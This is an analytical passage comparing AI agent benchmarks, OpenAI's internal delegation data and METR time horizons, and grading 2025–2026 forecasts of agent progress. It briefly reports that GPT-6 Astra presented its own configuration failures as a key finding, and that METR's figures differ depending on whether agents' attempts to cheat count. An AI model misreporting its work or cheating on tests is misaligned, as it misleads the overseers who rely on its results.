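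The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in 23 fields. Human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. According to a reader's comment on Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), 45.6% of the failures were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed.

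GPT-5 scored 38.8% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the age of the models doesn't explain the difference. The tasks explain much of it. A GDPval task comes with a clear brief and the necessary files, and the result is usually a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that took people about 29 hours on average. Many of them involve video, 3D models or sound, which the agents of 2025 could hardly produce or check.

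The two benchmarks also apply different standards. In GDPval's blind comparisons, a report with a serious mistake can still beat a colleague's report, since that one may have mistakes too. The Remote Labor Index tests whether a client could use the work, and a client who needs a working animation gets little from one that is 90% finished. GDPval is therefore better evidence about the quality of office documents, and the Remote Labor Index about whether a customer could hand over a whole project. The index's 2.5% result is more than a year old and is weak evidence about current agents.

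Critics also dispute GDPval's choice of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object that GDPval picks fields by their share of the economy, although many tasks aren't valuable enough to justify the price of a leading model. Their own suite, GDPx, has 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to track the best models, but it makes GDPx scores a poor guide to the economy as a whole, which GDPval was meant to cover.

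### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, including graphic design and research planning, and scored them against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

Hong and colleagues count a score of 65% as a failure, since Epoch AI would reject or revise such work from an employee. The score also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements. The models were good at proposing research directions and worse at turning them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a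 cluttered chart even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to follow.

The models did better on coding and data analysis, where the goals are clearer. Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one attempt and the group now partly automates that step. The average therefore leaves out work that agents already do well enough.

Even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's own capabilities index, fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test. In METR's judgment tasks, Kinniment and colleagues similarly found no evaluation designs that METR would use. Both groups tested research judgment against their own staff's standards, so the findings may not extend to more routine office work.

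### OpenAI's record of delegated research

Companies that develop AI can observe how agents do on the tasks their own researchers need done, which no benchmark measures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company does this. A model reads the record of an agent session, estimates how long the task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions whose outcome is uncertain.

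A second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on November 18. It gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success roughly tripled in both rows within seven months. They tripled about every eight months on OSWorld, so agents improved at this work about as fast as on a typical benchmark.

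But OpenAI warned that researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems and 25% of the time at writing code to run and serve finished models. If researchers had shifted a fifth of all their requests from the second type to the first, the overall success rate would have risen by about 11 points with no improvement in the agents.

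The bias could also be in the opposite direction. The September report found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks over time, and people who trust an agent more will give it harder problems. The time bands control for length but not for other kinds of difficulty.

The unaided success rate also omits tasks that agents completed with human help. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention, so the total success rate was more than twice the unaided rate. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern works under human direction, and only for that reason is its ability to do such tasks consistent with a 35% success rate on much shorter ones.

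OpenAI's researchers find agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The question was hypothetical. In interviews, researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI examined came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

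### Naam's comparison with METR's trend

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, questioned predictions of runaway progress in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* His later piece, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), argues more specifically that data from OpenAI and Google contradict the time horizons people extrapolate from METR's chart, and that the gap is growing.

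METR has not published horizons for the newest models, so Naam estimated them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For the best model as of September 1, 2026, this gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI's internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google's (about 9 minutes). When he used the models that the companies' data covered, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. The second comparison is fairer, since there is no reason to expect one model's results at work to match another's benchmark scores.

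A ratio of 33 is still very large. Naam takes it as evidence that real work is far messier than benchmark tasks, as METR's critics had already argued on theoretical grounds. The reports from maintainers and from Epoch AI support this view. But the comparison involves several differences besides messiness, and each could explain part of the gap.

One difference is whose time the hours measure. METR timed contractors who were new to the code, and the code's maintainers were 5 to 18 times as fast on a handful of tasks. OpenAI's estimates presumably describe a researcher who knows the company's systems. If the same difference in speed applied here, a ratio of 33 would shrink to between 2 and 7. A handful of tasks is weak evidence for such a large correction, but some correction is certainly necessary.

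Naam's readers objected that the ECI may be the wrong measure for this purpose, and the objection has some merit. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 166 points overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, so an estimate based on the overall score will be too high for programming work. The error is probably small, though. The two-point difference is half the gap between GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 162, and a time horizon is unlikely to grow many times over in half a model generation.

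A horizon measured by METR allows a comparison without the index. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat count as failures, and 71 hours if they are excluded. The October figures for the two time bands imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's research tasks. METR's estimates are between 5 and 32 times as long, even though GPT-5.6 Sol was no longer OpenAI's best model by October.

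Readers also pointed out that some delegated tasks may be impossible. METR confirmed that a person could complete each task in its first suite. Nobody checks a researcher's requests this way, and they may require access the agent doesn't have or an experiment that was never going to work. If more than a fifth of the requests are impossible, however short they are, no agent can succeed at 80% of them, and there is no 80% horizon. Because Naam's comparison uses an 80% standard, it is very sensitive to the share of impossible tasks, which nobody has measured.

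### Lower horizons, but not clearly slower growth

There is good evidence that agents do worse at real work than on benchmarks. Naam also claims that they improve much more slowly at real work, which needs separate evidence. If real-work horizons were always 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but doubled just as often, agents would reach any given horizon at real work about five doublings later, a delay of less than two years at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling. If real-work horizons double more slowly, the delay gets longer every year.

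OpenAI's two time bands allow a rough check with the logistic curve that METR uses, treating them as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. Three versions of the calculation give quite different answers about reliability:

| Assumption | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the curve fitted to each month | 51 min to 2.2 hours | 5 months | 13 to 16 min | 19 months |
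| Slope fixed at 0.6, as in METR's first study | 40 min to 2.6 hours | 3.6 months | 8 to 31 min | 3.6 months |
| Slope fitted, and 30% of tasks impossible | 1.5 to 5.7 hours | 3.6 months | 25 to 78 min | 4.3 months |

The first row is consistent with Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. In this row, the 80% horizon hardly grows at all, but the 50% horizon doubles every five months, close to the 4.3 months in METR's trend. The curve became flatter between March and October because agents improved more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones.

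A flatter curve could mean that agents keep making occasional mistakes on short tasks while getting much better at long ones. Impossible tasks could also flatten the curve by leaving agents less room to improve on short tasks. The 30% in the last row is an assumption, taken from OpenAI's estimate for the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon doubles as fast as METR's but is still only 78 minutes.

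All these 80% horizons lie well outside the two bands, and changes in delegation affect every number in the table. The data show a much shorter horizon on real work than on benchmarks, and nothing in the table would bring it near 26.7 hours. They do not show that agents improve more slowly at real work.

OpenAI may also be a poor guide to other companies. The blogger nostalgebraist writes in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to gain ECI points about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's have since improved faster than OpenAI's. If so, seven months of OpenAI data from 2026 could miss an acceleration at other companies.

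*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion. GPT-6.2 is not far behind Claude Opus 5.5, so if AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI should see a large effect too. OpenAI researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly leveled off. Limited computing power could produce that pattern even if agents do excellent work, because experiments need much more of it than writing code does. OpenAI's September report names computing power as one of the limits on its research.

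Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, which is a looser standard than finishing it unaided. Some of the ratings come from Claude itself. Naam wants Anthropic to release data as detailed as OpenAI's, which outsiders would need to calculate a comparable time horizon for Anthropic's work.

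## How forecasts of agent scores turned out

Forecasters have published predictions of many of these scores, usually a year or less ahead. For 2025, they overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated it on OSWorld and Cybench. For 2026, most of them underestimated how fast time horizons would grow, but the highest forecasts still look too high.

### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest asked people to predict the best score any AI system would have by December 31, 2025 on each of five benchmarks, four of which test agents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that 421 people responded, most of whom found the survey through X or AI Digest's newsletter. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task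 better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well those groups would have forecast.

*What will be the best normalized score achieved* is a prediction market that copied the survey's RE-Bench question. Its rules allow any scaffold or tools, as long as the system works within realistic limits and has no unfair advantage over the people it is compared with.

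The forecasting website Metaculus hosted versions of the same questions, but in February 2025 each had only three or four forecasters. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, made its own predictions for particular dates.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey: RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
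| AI Digest survey: OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| AI Digest survey: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Metaculus: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 77.3% | 80.9% | Slightly too low |
| Metaculus: OSWorld, end of 2025 | 52.3% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Metaculus: Cybench, end of 2025 | 62.3% | 82% | Too low |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
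| *AI 2027* chart: 80% horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 1.5 hours at most | Too high |

The survey figures are median forecasts. On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The result on the fifth benchmark, a set of hard math problems called FrontierMath, was 40.7%, almost exactly the median forecast of 40%.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within about 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld and 70% for Cybench. Most respondents were therefore suitably unsure about the first two benchmarks and somewhat overconfident about Cybench. However, fewer than half gave usable ranges, and those who did may have been the more careful forecasters.

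Expecting human-level AI soon made little difference to accuracy. Respondents who expected it by 2030 averaged −0.01 on the benchmark questions and the others averaged +0.06, on a leaderboard where scores ran from about −6 to 2. Cotra came third overall, although she later wrote that she had overestimated nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Three of *AI 2027*'s contributors also did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* lists them in 10th, 16th and 41st place out of 413, and each scored worst on a benchmark where they had predicted too much progress. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, chose the scoring method and decided how the questions resolved, so he kept his own name off the leaderboard.

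### How *AI 2027* compared with events

*AI 2027* describes a future in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. It includes numbers for checking later whether actual progress was keeping pace with the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

The scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified was one of the clearest misses. It was 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% in June 2026, so agents passed 85% at most about a year late.

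How slow progress looks depends on the starting score. Lifland and Kokotajlo start from 72%, roughly the score OpenAI had announced for o3. From there, scores rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about a fifth of the predicted gain. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) said the best score at the time of publication was about 64%. From that starting score, agents made half of the predicted gain.

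*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged the forecasts more favorably, concluding that the predictions for August 2025 came true in September. For OSWorld, that conclusion depends on treating OSWorld-Verified as the same test, and the high score the post cites came from a scaffold that made ten attempts and picked one. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.2% that September, well short of the predicted 85%.

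The time-horizon prediction has two versions. The 80% horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace shown in the chart published with the scenario, but that chart contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo also compare the horizon with a central run of their original forecasting model, and it grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by that run. Readers in 2025 saw the chart, so 0.66 is the fairer measure of the published forecast, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model behind it.

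The authors got the overall 65% by averaging over categories, because seven of the 15 individual predictions concern computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Agents kept pace with the scenario in 2025, but this only weakly supports the rest of it, because the growth it predicts accelerates. The same model run predicts an 80% horizon of about three work weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. The best figure METR had published by May was 3.1 hours. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings, or one about every 45 days, and METR has reported nothing close to that rate.

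### Cotra's 24 hours

On January 14, 2026, Cotra (2026) forecast that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave 15 hours as her 20th percentile and about 40 hours as her 80th. The record was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Her forecast was higher than the long-run trend, which implied a little under 20 hours, because growth might have sped up.

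Seven weeks later, Cotra called her forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. She distrusted the exact number, but the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. With ten months left in the year, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks by the end of it. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then.

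Cotra reasoned partly that very long tasks may be easier than their length suggests. Several people can often split a month-long project into parts and work on them at the same time, which they can't usefully do with an hour of debugging. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour parts, and other agents could manage the work, they might handle software projects of almost any size. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

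METR's November results fall between her two forecasts. According to Faisal, who cites The Information, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the March guess has so far been too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Forty hours was also the 80th percentile of her January forecast, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should see results at or above that level one time in five. The January forecast was more accurate than the March revision, which relied on one very uncertain estimate.

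She also predicted that the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169 during 2026. GPT-6 Astra had reached 166 by autumn, and newer models have scored higher, so this forecast looks about right.

Cotra's ten other capability forecasts were not based on benchmarks. Five were tasks that she thought agents had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five were harder versions with a 20% chance. In mid-August, she judged in *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) that models had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they could plan a child's birthday party, and no coherent four-minute video had yet appeared. Of the harder tasks, they had arguably done only one, producing publishable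 mathematics. Nobody had documented an AI organizing a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Her probabilities implied about five successes by December, or three by mid-August if they arrived evenly. Three had been reached by then, or four counting the disputed mathematics milestone, so her estimate depends heavily on that one case.

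### Panels of experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting world events). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that nearly all of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were saying, and that the experts disagreed widely with each other, which a median doesn't show.

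Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 hours for superforecasters and 3 hours for the public (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median and was within half an hour of the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

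Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel in August 2025, had forecast six hours. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) considered that forecast on track in October.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Predicted | Result so far | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January: 50% horizon | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Too low |
| Cotra, March: 50% horizon | Over 100 hours | About 40 hours | Too high |
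| Cotra, January: Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | At least 166 | About right |
| Experts, April–May: 80% horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Too low |
| Superforecasters, April–May: 80% horizon | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Too low |
| Public, April–May: 80% horizon | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Too low |
| Todd: 80% horizon | 6 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Open |
| *AI 2027* model run: 80% horizon | About 120 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Too high |

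### Which groups did best?

Todd also compares groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He ranked the groups by comparing individual forecasts with events, without applying one scoring rule to every forecast.

The biggest errors Todd describes have little to do with agents. His own worst forecasts were for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming. He predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. On LiveCodeBench Pro he predicted 23%, and models scored 53% a year early. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. Todd writes that AI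 seems to have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in September 2026, which would make the median date about 28 years too late. Forecasts of benchmark scores were never that far off, and forecasters could extrapolate those from earlier scores.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline also biases the results toward finding that people were too cautious. If a model beats a forecast for December in May, we already know the forecast was too low, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year ends. Todd himself says that his prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still turn out to be too high.

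In spring 2026, the institute asked all three groups two questions about time horizons, and superforecasters were no more cautious than experts on either. They expected a slightly longer horizon by December than experts did, and their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Since summer 2025, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by about twice as much as experts had. Superforecasters may have lagged in 2025 but mostly caught up by spring 2026.

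Todd's verdict on company leaders seems generous. He suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. A prediction that takes 18 months instead of six has come true at a third of the expected pace, well below the 65% to 75% in *AI 2027*'s self-assessment. It is also easier to count a loosely worded statement as nearly right than a forecast of a specific score by a specific date.

### Choosing between the old trend and the new one

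Most errors in forecasts for 2026 came from the choice of which growth rate to extend. The table extends the best time horizon known when each forecast was made to December 31, 2026, using three of METR's doubling times.

| Doubling time | 50% horizon, from 4.8 hours in November 2025 | 80% horizon, from 1.5 hours in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 212 days (all models since 2019) | 18 hours | 3.5 hours |
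| 131 days (models since 2023) | 40 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days (models since 2024) | 110 hours | 11 hours |

The experts' median of 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours match the old seven-month trend. Todd's forecast of six hours fits the 131-day trend. Cotra's January median lies between the first two rows, and her March guess is close to the third. The panelists would have reached the same medians by extending a trend line, but the match doesn't prove that they did so.

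Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the two rates. That was reasonable at the time but is harder to defend for April 2026, when METR's faster estimates had been public for almost three months. The panel's longer-range forecasts implied even slower growth. Going from 1.5 to 8 hours takes 2.4 doublings. Even at 212 days each, those would be complete by September 2027, before the median date of either the superforecasters or the experts.

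Forecasts that extended the fastest growth have failed too. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back at arguments that heavy use of reinforcement learning might produce a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as spending on such training reached its limits. The Information's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, equals the same tenfold annual growth, so growth had not yet slowed.

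### Misjudging particular suites

The forecasts in the survey for 2025 were wrong in a different way. Respondents expected similar progress on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but agents improved much more on Cybench. Converting scores to odds of success makes gains from different starting levels comparable. The median forecasts implied that the odds would roughly triple on both benchmarks, but they rose more than eightfold on Cybench and only 1.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

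| Suite | Score at the time | Predicted growth in odds | Actual growth in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| Cybench | 35% | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |

Some respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified scores would climb because developers were tuning their models to the benchmark and because scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve. Epoch AI found these arguments sound and was puzzled that scores stalled near 80%. The forecasts were early by half a year at most, since Claude Fable 5 scored well above 88% the following June.

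Forecasters who predicted low scores on Cybench often cited its difficulty instead of extrapolating from past scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because they might attract scrutiny, but the companies did publish them. On OSWorld, cautious forecasters expected poor vision to hold agents back, but agents could complete many of the tasks without using the graphical interface.

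OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* found that later respondents were generally more optimistic. On FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 24%, forecasts made before the announcement were too low and those made after it were too high. For SWE-bench Verified, the survey still gave 55% as the reference score for several weeks after o3 had reached 71.7%, so some respondents were extrapolating from an outdated number.

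### Results that were hard to pin down

A forecast can also look wrong because the result is uncertain. AI Digest's survey first used 66.3% as the 2025 result for OSWorld and later changed it to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error. Most of OSWorld's tasks had also been revised in July 2025. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. The Cybench result covers 39 of the 40 tasks. A question about OpenAI's rating of its models' persuasive abilities had no answer because the company dropped the category.

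Forecasts of time horizons are even harder to judge. METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. Judged against that model alone, Cotra's forecast of 24 hours could look far too high or far too low.

The problem is worse because METR replaced its task suite twice after Cotra made her forecast, so errors in the human times may not have affected her starting value and the result equally. ErnestScribbler estimates that a shared error in these times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The middle of Cotra's range, from 15 to 40 hours, spans a factor of only 2.7. She had expected new tasks and chose not to adjust for them.

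Few benchmark suites last long enough for forecasts more than a year or two ahead. When Lifland and Kokotajlo listed the benchmarks they considered most important for 2026, *AI 2027* had a prediction for only one of them, the coding time horizon. The others did not exist when they wrote the scenario.
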